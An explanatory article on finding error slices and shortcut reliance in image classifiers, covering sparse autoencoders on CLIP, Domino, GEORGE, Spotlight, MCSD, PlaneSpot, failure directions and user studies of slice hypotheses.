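# Diagnosing image classifier errors and hidden failure slices with sparse dictionary latents

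## Error slices, shortcuts and sparse dictionaries

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "landbird" and "waterbird" or "harmless mole" and "melanoma". Developers train it on pictures with known labels and then measure its accuracy, the share of new pictures that it labels correctly. Accuracy is an average, so a classifier with 97% accuracy may still make most of its errors on a single kind of picture.

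An *error slice* is a set of images that share a recognisable property and on which a classifier is clearly less accurate than average. If the images are labelled for that property, it is easy to find the slice by grouping them by label and comparing accuracies, but these labels usually don't exist. *Slice discovery* means finding error slices automatically without them.

Many error slices come from a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of cows. If nearly every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, a network can do well by detecting grass, but it will then fail on a cow on a beach. The paper also describes a pneumonia classifier that could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token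 on the scan. It made reasonably good predictions by combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate, but did worse on scans from new hospitals. Shortcuts are hard to notice because test images from the same source as the training images contain the same cue, so a classifier that relies on it still scores well.

Sparse autoencoders are one way to look for such cues. They break a network's internal representation of an image into a long list of candidate features, in the hope that the grass or the metal token will appear as a separate feature.

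### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

To study shortcuts, researchers need a dataset with a known shortcut. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built one called Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They started with a collection of photographs that includes an outline of every bird, cut out the birds, and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other birds count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on making classifiers robust to shortcuts, lists the counts for the four combinations of bird and background. The last column shows how a classifier would do if it used only the background.

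| Group | Training images | Test images | Background-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% |
| All | 4,795 | 5,794 | |

This classifier uses no information about birds, yet it correctly labels 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%) and mislabels the other 240. Sagawa and colleagues split each class in the test set evenly between the two backgrounds, so the classifier scores exactly 50% there.

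Those 240 images are *bias-conflicting*, meaning that they break the usual link between class and shortcut. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) defines an image as bias-conflicting if a rule that uses only the shortcut misclassifies it, and bias-aligned if that rule classifies it correctly. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are also the two error slices that a discovery method should find in Waterbirds.

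*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the combination of class and attribute where the classifier does worst. It is 0% for the background-only classifier. Real networks do better, but by less than their average accuracy suggests. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the ordinary way and measured 97.3% average accuracy on the Waterbirds test set and 60.0% on the worst group. The average stays high because it weights each test group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so getting 40% of them wrong lowers the average by about half a percentage point.

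The same network labelled all the training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so it made no training errors that could reveal the slice, and finding it requires held-out images. Sagawa and colleagues point out that their validation set, the held-out images used for tuning, is more balanced than usual. An ordinary project would hold out a random part of the training data, which would contain a few dozen bias-conflicting images at most.

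Worst-group accuracy also varies widely with training details. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what the background-only rule would give. *ExMap* reports a worst-group accuracy of 76.8% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. Comparisons are therefore safest within one paper. A smaller problem is that some Waterbirds labels are wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on both the original dataset and a version with corrected labels.

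The other standard dataset is CelebA, which contains celebrity photographs, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. In Sagawa and colleagues' task, the label is whether the person's hair is blond and the shortcut is gender, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Their ResNet-50 reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on its worst group.

Papers use CelebA for different tasks, however. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) makes sex the label and treats hair colour as one of the cues. Blond men are an error slice in both tasks, but a hair-colour classifier mislabels them as dark-haired, while a sex classifier mislabels them as women.

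### CLIP

Several dictionaries in the later cases describe the internal representations of CLIP, a model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length, so an image can be compared with a sentence. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is high when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. For each image in a large batch, training raises the similarity to its own text and lowers the similarity to the other texts in the batch. To classify an image without further training, one writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a gull", encodes the sentences, and picks the class whose sentence is most similar to the image. CLIP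 reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training images.

CLIP is useful for diagnosis because it was trained on image captions rather than one set of classes. The captions mention beaches, text and equipment as well as the main object, so the image vectors tend to carry information about these too, and the text encoder can help describe them in words.

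The relevant image encoders are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and compute a vector for each patch at every layer, plus one vector that gathers information about the whole image. The version that Lim, Choi and colleagues study in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (2025) has 14 × 14 = 196 patches, with 768 numbers for each.

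### The sparse autoencoder

In practice, a single number among the 768 responds to several unrelated things, rather than only to water or only to beaks. The common explanation, which Lim and colleagues adopt, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to undo the overlay. It is a small network that rewrites an encoder's activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. That set is its *dictionary*, and each entry is a *latent*. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, write it as follows, with x for the activation vector of one patch:

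$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\, f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The left-hand formula is the encoder, which computes one value per latent and uses the ReLU function to replace negative values with zero. The result, f(x), is the list of latent activations, which measure how strongly each latent is present in the patch. The right-hand formula is the decoder. Each latent has its own direction, a column of W_dec, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its activation and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. The two b terms are learned offsets. The dictionary is much larger than the activation it describes. Lim and colleagues use 49,152 latents for an activation of 768 numbers.

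Training minimises the loss

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is large when the rewritten activation has lost information. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all latent activations times a constant λ. Every active latent adds to this penalty, so training pushes most of them to zero. Without it, the SAE could reproduce x perfectly by spreading it over thousands of latents, which would be no easier to interpret than x itself. Some SAEs replace the penalty with a *top-k* rule, which keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. The idea goes back to the k-sparse autoencoders that Makhzani and Frey applied to images in 2013.

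Labels play no part in any of this. The SAE has no list of concepts to match, and people name a latent afterwards by looking at its *reference images*, the pictures in which it is most active. Lim and colleagues found latents for colours, for objects, for a dog's nose, and one that responds to the written word "milk". They also found many rarely active latents whose reference images have nothing obvious in common. (Whether even a tidy-looking latent is good evidence of a cause is a harder matter, which comes later.)

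A toy example with two numbers per patch shows the arithmetic. Suppose the dictionary has four latents with these directions:

- "bird beak": (0.6, 0.8)
- "water": (0.8, −0.6)
- "grass": (−0.6, −0.8)
- "sand": (−0.8, 0.6)

In this example, the offsets are zero and the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, then sets negative results to zero. One patch of a photograph shows a gull's head in front of a lake, and its activation is (3.4, 1.2). Neither number corresponds to "beak" or "water" by itself, but the encoder gives 0.6 × 3.4 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 3.0 for "bird beak" and 0.8 × 3.4 − 0.6 × 1.2 = 2.0 for "water". The results for "grass" and "sand" are negative, so they become zero. The decoder adds 3.0 times the beak direction to 2.0 times the water direction, which gives (3.4, 1.2) again. The reconstruction is perfect, so the loss is just the penalty, 5λ.

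Suppose a classifier takes this activation and computes a waterbird score, equal to the first number minus half the second, and answers "waterbird" when the score is above 1. For this patch the score is 3.4 − 0.6 = 2.8. Because the activation is a sum of latents, the score can be split the same way, with 0.6 from the beak and 2.2 from the water. Each of these numbers is an *attribution*, an estimate of how much one latent contributed to one prediction. *Ablation* checks the estimate by setting the latent to zero and observing how the prediction changes. Without "water" the activation is (1.8, 2.4), the score drops to 0.6, and the answer changes to "landbird". The original answer was correct, since a gull is a waterbird, but it depended on the lake. Attribution and ablation agree exactly here because the example is linear, but they can differ in a deep network, where layers after the SAE can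 respond to a change in ways the estimate misses.

These activations are per patch and show where a latent is present, but a search for error slices needs one value per image, which can be computed in more than one way. Suppose the gull photograph has four patches, with "water" at 2, 4, 3 and 0 and "bird beak" at 3, 0, 0 and 0. Lim and colleagues count the patches in which a latent is above a small threshold, which gives 3 for water and 1 for the beak. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) takes the mean, which gives 2.25 and 0.75. Both methods give higher values to latents that cover a lot of the picture. With 196 patches, a small watermark that activates its latent at 3 in a single patch has a mean of about 0.015, so it could easily rank below a faint stretch of sky.

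### Precision@10

To compare discovery methods, researchers run them on datasets such as Waterbirds, where the true error slices are known, and count how many of the right images come back. The usual score is *Precision@10*, which comes from Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*. A method returns several discovered slices and ranks the images in each by how strongly they belong to it. For a true slice S* and a discovered slice S, let P₁₀(S*, S) be the share of the ten top-ranked images of S that belong to S*. Each true slice then gets matched with the discovered slice that suits it best, and the score is the average over the m true slices:

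$$\text{Precision@10} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j P_{10}(S^*_i, S_j)$$

Say a method returns three slices on Waterbirds. The top ten images of slice A include 8 landbirds on water and no waterbirds on land. The counts are 3 and 6 for slice B, and 1 and 2 for slice C. Landbirds on water match best with slice A, at 0.8, and waterbirds on land match best with slice B, at 0.6. Precision@10 is the mean of these two scores, 0.7.

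The score counts only the top ten images in each slice, so a slice of 500 images can score 1.0 even if the other 490 are a random mix. Two true slices can match the same discovered slice, and a method that returns more slices has more chances at a good match. The score expected by chance depends on the mix of images. Ten random pictures from the Waterbirds test set would include, on average, 39% landbirds on water and 11% waterbirds on land, so a single random slice would score about 0.25. With the training set's proportions, it would score about 0.025.

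### Which images, what cue, and does it matter to the output?

Precision@10 grades a method on whether it finds the right images. That is only part of a diagnosis, and three questions are worth putting to every case:

- Which images fail?
- What cue do they share?
- Does the classifier's output depend on that cue?

A method can answer any one of these well and leave the others open.

Finding the images a classifier gets wrong requires labelled images outside the training set, and these must include the failures. Choi and Lim argue that if birds nearly always appear with ocean in the training data, and the test images contain no birds without ocean, a method that starts from errors cannot detect the bias because the bias causes no errors on the test images.

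The shared cue can be hard to name because images that fail together usually have several things in common. One Waterbirds slice consists of landbirds on water, but Konforti and colleagues found that their own classifiers still got about 80% of these images right. A water background makes an error more likely but isn't enough to cause one, so something else must separate the failing fifth from the rest.

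People most often skip the question of whether the classifier depends on the cue, because a cue that fits the failures neatly seems to answer it already. An experiment by Nam and colleagues shows that a network can make almost no use of a cue that is strongly correlated with the label in its training data. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour and digit nearly always went together in the training images, then tested on images in which the two were unrelated. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3%, against 96.4% for one trained on images with unrelated colours and digits, so the first network had relied heavily on colour. A network trained to name the colour scored 99.97%, against 100%, so it had made practically no use of the digit, although the correlation in its training data was just as strong. Nam and colleagues conclude that a network picks up a misleading cue only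 when the cue is easier to learn than the real task, and colour is easier than shape.

A classifier can also learn a cue whose correlation with the class is negligible. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a handful of images of one class in training sets of at least 50,000 images. They then measured a "spurious score", the share of test images for which adding the pattern raises the predicted probability of that class by more than a set threshold (0.1 when there are ten classes). With a pattern of random noise, one to three altered training images were enough to raise the score markedly. Three images would barely change a count of how often the cue and class occur together. The strength of that correlation therefore does not establish whether the classifier uses the cue.

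An intervention settles whether a classifier relies on a cue by changing only that cue and checking whether the output changes. Yang and colleagues make the change in the image. Stevens and colleagues change an SAE latent instead. They encode the activation, record the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, change the latent, decode, add the unreconstructed part back, and run the rest of the network. Adding that part back ensures that any difference in the output comes from the change to the latent and not from the SAE's reconstruction error.

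This second route works only if the classifier takes its input from the encoder that the dictionary describes. Suppose the classifier is a separate ResNet-50 and the dictionary was trained on CLIP's activations. The "water" latent can still split the test images into those with water and those without, and the classifier's accuracy may well be lower on one group. But setting the latent to zero doesn't affect the ResNet-50, which never receives CLIP's activations. Testing whether its predictions depend on the water requires changing the water in the images themselves.

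## Domino: clustering a classifier's errors in an image–text embedding

Domino is a slice discovery method that Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022. It represents each image by a single CLIP vector, its *embedding*, and looks for groups of images that have similar embeddings and that the classifier gets wrong in the same way. It does not use a dictionary. Researchers usually compare the results of newer methods with Domino's, as Konforti and colleagues did in 2026.

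Domino needs a trained classifier and a labelled validation set. It uses only the classifier's predictions, so it works even when the model's internals are inaccessible.

### From images to a described slice

Eyuboglu and colleagues first run every validation image through CLIP's image encoder. They then compress each embedding to 128 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most.

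The second step sorts the images into clusters. Clustering the embeddings alone would give groups such as beach scenes and forest scenes, whether or not the classifier makes errors on them. Domino therefore also uses each image's true label and predicted label. It treats the images as a mixture of k̄ clusters, each with its own typical embedding, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predicted labels, and adjusts all of these to maximise the log-likelihood:

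$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{\bar k}\pi_j\;\mathcal N(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\;p_j(y_i)^{\gamma}\;\hat p_j(\hat y_i)^{\gamma}$$

Here zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ is its true label and ŷᵢ is the classifier's prediction. For cluster j, πⱼ is the share of all images in it, and 𝒩 is a Gaussian density with mean μⱼ and covariance Σⱼ. The last two factors are the share of the cluster's images with true label yᵢ and the share with prediction ŷᵢ. So an image fits a cluster well if it looks like the other images there and has the same true label and prediction as most of them.

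The exponent γ sets how much the labels count relative to the embedding. At γ = 0 the labels have no effect, and Domino becomes ordinary clustering by appearance. A large γ favours clusters that contain a single kind of error, even if the images look less alike. Eyuboglu and colleagues use γ = 10. They advise users to lower it when the slices look incoherent and to raise it when the classifier does well on them.

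Suppose a classifier labels an image of a landbird on water as "waterbird", and there are two clusters of equal size. Cluster A holds mostly waterbirds on water that the classifier gets right. In this cluster, 10% of the true labels are "landbird" and 90% of the predictions are "waterbird". Cluster B holds mostly errors, and 80% of its true labels are "landbird" while 80% of its predictions are "waterbird". Based on appearance alone, the image fits A eight times as well as it fits B.

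- With γ = 0, A wins by 8 to 1.
- With γ = 1, A scores 8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.72 and B scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so A still wins narrowly.
- With γ = 10, B wins by a factor of about 40 million.

The large exponent is needed because densities in 128 dimensions can easily differ by much more than a factor of eight, and the labels would then have no influence without it. Eyuboglu and colleagues also tried a simpler approach: appending the classifier's loss to the embedding as one extra number and clustering as usual. This often failed, probably because the other dimensions outweighed that number.

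Domino fits 25 clusters, many of which consist of images the classifier gets right. It returns the clusters whose mix of predictions differs most from their mix of true labels. In cluster B, 80% of the images are landbirds but the classifier labels only 20% as landbirds, so B would rank high. A cluster with equal numbers of both kinds of error would rank at the bottom, because its predictions and true labels would have the same mix. Eyuboglu and colleagues make such clusters less likely by starting the fit from clusters that each contain almost entirely one combination of true and predicted label.

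The third step describes each slice in words. If Domino simply averaged the embeddings of misclassified landbirds on water, the result would mostly encode "bird". It therefore subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, which leaves whatever sets the slice apart from that class (ideally, the water). Then it picks the phrase t whose CLIP text embedding has the largest dot product with the difference:

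$$\arg\max_t\; z_t^{\text{text}}\cdot(\bar z_{\text{slice}}-\bar z_{\text{class}})$$

The phrases come from a fixed list. For ImageNet, the list was "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, used Domino to examine how well a widely used ResNet-18, a small image network trained on ImageNet, detects cars. The network made 155 errors on 50,000 validation images, and scrolling through them shows no obvious pattern. Domino's slices included car interiors, vintage trucks, racing cars and police vehicles. The images in one further slice seemed to have nothing in common. Whether a coherent slice matters depends on the use. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* gives the example of a self-driving car company, which may not care about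 photographs of car interiors, and a sports broadcaster, which would care a lot about racing cars.

### Testing on planted slices

Nobody has a complete list of a real classifier's error slices, so a demonstration like this can't show what the method missed. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore planted slices by altering datasets so that a classifier trained on them would probably do badly on a known group of images. They kept a case only if accuracy on that group was at least 10 points lower than on the other images. This gave 1,235 cases, which they call settings.

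| Type of slice | How they planted it | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Cut a subclass to 1–10% of its class | 202 |
| Correlated | Select images so that the label and another attribute have a correlation of 0.2–0.8 | 706 |
| Noisily labelled | Give 1–30% of a subclass wrong labels | 327 |

Of these settings, 984 use natural images from CelebA and ImageNet, 221 use chest X-rays and 30 use recordings of brain activity. Only the correlated settings involve shortcuts, and the slice to find in them is the set of bias-conflicting images.

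One example uses 30,000 CelebA photographs, selected so that wearing a necktie and wearing eyeglasses had a correlation of 0.8. A classifier trained on them to detect neckties correctly labelled 99.1% of people without a necktie, but only 51.9% of those who also wore glasses. Domino returned a slice of 69 images, nearly all of people with glasses and no tie, with a Precision@10 of 100%.

Domino recovered 36% of the planted slices, while no earlier method recovered more than 23%. In the natural-image settings, its top-ranked description was the slice's name or a synonym 35% to 41% of the time, depending on the type of slice. The name was among its top ten phrases about half the time.

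To find out which parts of Domino help, Eyuboglu and colleagues changed one step at a time. With natural images and trained classifiers, CLIP embeddings gave a Precision@10 nearly 15 points higher than the classifier's own activations, which earlier methods had used. But BiT, an image encoder trained without captions, did just as well as CLIP. CLIP beat BiT, by 9 points, only when simulated predictions replaced the trained classifiers. For real classifiers, then, CLIP's clear advantage over BiT is that it allows Domino to describe a slice in words.

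The clustering step had mixed results too. On rare and noisily labelled slices of natural images, Domino's mixture model reached a Precision@10 of 0.639, roughly double the score of the next-best method, even though every method received the same embeddings. On correlated slices, it scored lower than a baseline that sorts images by true and predicted label without clustering them. If a necktie classifier relies on glasses, for example, most of its false positives will be people wearing glasses, so a list of false positives already contains the right images. But the list doesn't show which cue the classifier relied on, and if two shortcuts cause the same kind of error, their images are mixed together.

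### GEORGE, Spotlight and manifold compactness

Most slice discovery methods embed the images, sometimes compress the embeddings, cluster them, and rank the clusters by how badly the classifier performs on them (*Slicing Through Bias*, 2024). They differ mainly in which embedding they use and how they take errors into account.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduces GEORGE, which uses the classifier's features, the activations just before its final layer. GEORGE compresses these features, splits each class into clusters and chooses the number of clusters automatically. It then trains a new classifier to do well on the cluster where it performs worst, using the method that Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to test.

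A good argument for using the classifier's own features is that its prediction depends only on them. If waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water had the same distribution of features, the classifier would be equally accurate on both, so a gap in accuracy means that the two groups' features differ at least somewhat. There is no such guarantee for CLIP embeddings, which may not encode the cue that the classifier uses.

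A small difference may still be hard to cluster cleanly. For each known slice, Sohoni and colleagues found the best-matching cluster in the training data. They measured its precision (the share of the cluster that belongs to the slice) and recall (the share of the slice that is in the cluster).

| Slice | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
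| Landbirds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Blond men, classifier's features | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Blond men, BiT features | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 |

A cluster that contains 91% of the waterbirds on land is useful for retraining, and GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.3% to 76.2%. The same cluster is much less useful for diagnosis, because about four in five of its images are waterbirds on water, and someone looking through it could easily miss the land backgrounds. Accuracy by cluster also understates how badly the original Waterbirds classifier fails. Its accuracy was 97.3% overall and 76.8% on the worst cluster, but only 63.3% on the true worst group.

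On CelebA, BiT features gave a much purer cluster of blond men, and retraining with them raised worst-group accuracy to 87.3%, compared with 53.7% for GEORGE with the classifier's own features. The classifier's own features worked better on the other datasets.

Spotlight, from d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, also uses the classifier's final features, but it doesn't divide up the whole dataset. It searches for one compact region where the average loss is high. Each image gets a weight that is 1 at the region's centre μ and falls to zero with distance, at a rate set by τ:

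$$k_i=\max\big(1-\tau\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2,\,0\big),\qquad \max_{\mu,\tau}\ \frac{\sum_i k_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i k_i}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i k_i\ge S$$

Here xᵢ is the feature vector of image i and ℓᵢ is the classifier's loss on it. Without the minimum size S, the region could shrink to the single image with the highest loss. For image models, d'Eon and colleagues set S to 2% of the dataset, since smaller regions showed no common theme and larger ones included too much. To find a second region, they reduce the losses of the images in the first and search again.

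They tried it on a classifier that predicts gender from faces. The first five regions contained faces in profile, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The faces within each of GEORGE's clusters on the same data had little in common beyond their label. On chest X-rays, d'Eon and colleagues report more ambiguous results. Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that a high loss can come from either a false positive or a false negative, so one region can mix the two. Domino keeps them apart by modelling labels and predictions separately.

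In Domino and Spotlight, the images in a slice resemble each other only because the method groups nearby embeddings. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, make coherence part of the objective. They link each image to its nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space, and define a slice's *manifold compactness* as the average number of an image's nearest neighbours that are also in the slice. Their method, MCSD, gives each image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

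$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j q_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i\le \alpha n$$

where qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is among the nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise, α caps the slice's share of the n images, and λ sets how much coherence counts against loss. Only the losses enter the formula, so the method also works on tasks other than classification. For a network that detects pedestrians in driving scenes, it returned images taken at night.

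On CelebA, Yu and colleagues trained a hair-colour classifier that correctly classified 76.4% of blond people. MCSD found a slice with 33.8% accuracy, and the sample images they show from it contain only men. Domino's slice had almost the same accuracy, 34.6%, but only a little more than half of its sample were men, which makes the pattern harder to see. MCSD's slice was also more compact (8.1 against 6.1), but this is weak evidence in its favour because MCSD directly maximises compactness.

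### When the benchmarks disagree

Yu and colleagues also ran MCSD on 886 of the natural-image settings released with Domino, and it had the highest Precision@10 for all three types of slice. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) ranks the older methods rather differently in its benchmark.

Plumb and colleagues generated simple pictures of coloured shapes and trained 100 classifiers to detect squares. They gave each classifier one to three error slices, which they call blind spots, by mislabelling every training image in a chosen group for each one. Because they controlled everything in the pictures, they could check that each classifier was about 99% accurate outside its blind spots and close to 0% accurate inside them.

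They also used a stricter measure than Precision@10. A discovered slice counts towards a blind spot only if at least 80% of the slice's images belong to that blind spot. The blind spot passes if the slices that count towards it together contain at least 80% of its images, and the *discovery rate* is the share of blind spots that pass. They repeated the test with photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects, and lowered both thresholds to 50%.

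PlaneSpot, in the table below, is their own method. It reduces the classifier's features to two dimensions, adds the classifier's confidence as a third, and clusters the result.

| Method | Precision@10, correlated | Precision@10, rare | Precision@10, noisy | Discovery rate, shapes | Discovery rate, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% | 64% | 38% |
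| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% | 88% | 48% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% | – | – |

The Precision@10 columns come from Yu and colleagues and the discovery rates from Plumb and colleagues. PlaneSpot is last on one benchmark and first on the other. The different measures may explain part of this, but how the slices were planted probably also matters. If every training image in a group has the wrong label, the classifier has to recognise the group to reproduce those labels, so its features will separate the group clearly. That helps methods that use the classifier's own features, such as PlaneSpot and Spotlight. If a subclass is merely rare in the training data, the classifier can reproduce the labels without representing the subclass separately.

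Domino, PlaneSpot and MCSD each outperform the methods they were compared with in the papers that introduced them. Yu and colleagues did not include the simple baseline that had beaten Domino, which sorts images by true and predicted label, so it is unclear whether MCSD's 47.4% on correlated slices beats it.

All the methods that Plumb and colleagues tested generally performed worse as the number of blind spots rose, on both shapes and photographs. Many of the failures on the shapes came from merging several blind spots into one slice. Earlier evaluations, including Domino's, had mostly used classifiers with a single planted slice, so they may overstate how well the methods would work on a classifier with several shortcuts.

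### Do people draw the right conclusion from a slice?

These methods select images partly because the classifier got them wrong, which can mislead readers. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is 90% accurate on images of zebras with people. A method could return only the 10% of these images that it misclassifies. The slice would be coherent and have an accuracy of 0%, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the classifier usually fails on zebras with people.

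Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often this kind of mistake happens. They trained a ResNet-18 to detect objects in COCO photographs, without planting any errors, and picked five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object they computed four slices with Domino and four with PlaneSpot, and drew four random samples of misclassified images as a baseline, for 60 slices in total.

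Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices without knowing where they came from. For each slice, they saw the top 20 images and wrote a hypothesis about which group the classifier fails on, such as "broccoli on pizza". Three students saw each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses.

The researchers then checked the hypotheses on a wider set of images. They used CLIP to find photographs that might fit each description, confirmed the matches by hand, and compared the classifier's accuracy on them with its accuracy on typical photographs of the same object. A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower on the matching photographs. They left out 44 hypotheses for which they found fewer than 15 matching images.

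Of the remaining 136 hypotheses, 73% were correct for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Four of the PlaneSpot paper's authors ran this study, so they are unlikely to have favoured Domino.

The percentages depend heavily on the method used to find matching images and on the images they are compared with. CLIP tends to retrieve clear, typical views. For example, the classifier detected broccoli in 88% of the photographs that best matched "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. Johnson and colleagues therefore repeated the check in two other ways.

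| Way of checking | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with typical photographs of the object | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Compare with all photographs of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| As above, but retrieve images that fit the hypothesis better than the object's name alone | 48% | 67% | 89% |

Domino comes first every time, but its share of wrong hypotheses ranges from 11% to 47%.

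Johnson and colleagues asked the students to mark which of the 20 images matched their hypothesis, and found practically no correlation (0.06) between the number of matches and whether the hypothesis was correct. When at least 15 images matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot slices. These results contradict many authors' assumption that if a slice is coherent, meaning that one description fits most of its images, the classifier must do badly on everything that fits the description. They also matter for MCSD, because Yu and colleagues explicitly put more weight on coherence than on low accuracy. MCSD's results on planted slices suggest that coherence helps to find a group that really is an error slice, but Yu and colleagues did not use new images to check hypotheses about unplanted errors.

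The three students also disagreed with each other. They all wrote equivalent hypotheses for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and they wrote three different hypotheses for 30%.

The study's participants were students looking at everyday objects, and a radiologist looking at X-rays might do better or worse. Even a correct hypothesis shows only that the classifier is less accurate on a group, not why. Broccoli on pizza may be hard to detect because of the pizza, or because the pieces are small and half covered in cheese. Finding out would require changing the photographs.

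A slice can also be too broad to be very useful. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) reports a test in which Domino's top slice contained 64% of all the objects the model had missed. Domino's descriptions could also be too generic to show what was special about a slice.

Eyuboglu and colleagues had anticipated some of this, warning that Domino could give people a false sense of security and listing user studies as future work. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) accepts the objection of Johnson and colleagues and treats discovered slices as a source of hypotheses. To test a hypothesis, it tries to collect every image that fits the slice's description, including those that the classifier gets right. *HiBug2* (2025) instead tags images with visual attributes first and then looks for combinations of attributes with many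 errors, so every slice has a description from the start.

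## Failure directions and FACTS: separating errors without a dictionary

Domino sorts images into many clusters and then picks out the clusters with unusual errors. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler method. For each class, it fits a single direction in CLIP's embedding space from the images the classifier gets right to the images it gets wrong.

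### Fitting a failure direction

The method needs a trained classifier and labelled held-out images. Take a classifier that labels faces as old or young. Jain and colleagues embed all the held-out "old" faces with CLIP, standardise the embeddings and scale each one to length 1. Each image i also gets a mark cᵢ, which is +1 if the classifier labelled it correctly and −1 if it didn't. They then fit a linear support vector machine (SVM), a simple model that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary:

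$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max\big(0,\;1-c_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big)$$

Here xᵢ is the embedding of image i, and w·xᵢ + b is its *decision value*, which is positive on the "correct" side of the boundary and negative on the "wrong" side. The sum penalises images that lie on the side that doesn't match their label, or too close to the boundary. The first term keeps w short, which widens the gap between the two groups, and C sets the balance between this term and the sum.

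The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary, so moving an embedding along w changes its decision value fastest. This makes w the *failure direction*, which points towards easy images, while −w points towards hard ones. Sorting the images of a class by decision value puts the most typical failures at one end and the most typical successes at the other.

To describe the direction in words, Jain and colleagues take a general caption such as "a photo of a person" and a list of more specific ones. They subtract the embedding r of the general caption from the embedding t of each specific one, which leaves only what the extra words add:

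$$d_t=\frac{t-r}{\lVert t-r\rVert}$$

Jain and colleagues describe the failures with the caption whose d_t has the lowest decision value. Domino instead looks for phrases close to the average of a cluster, and on the same faces it returned "a photo of carole lombard" and "a photo of a hungry man". The comparison is a little unfair to Domino, because Jain and colleagues built their caption list from CelebA's attributes, so it contained only sensible descriptions of faces.

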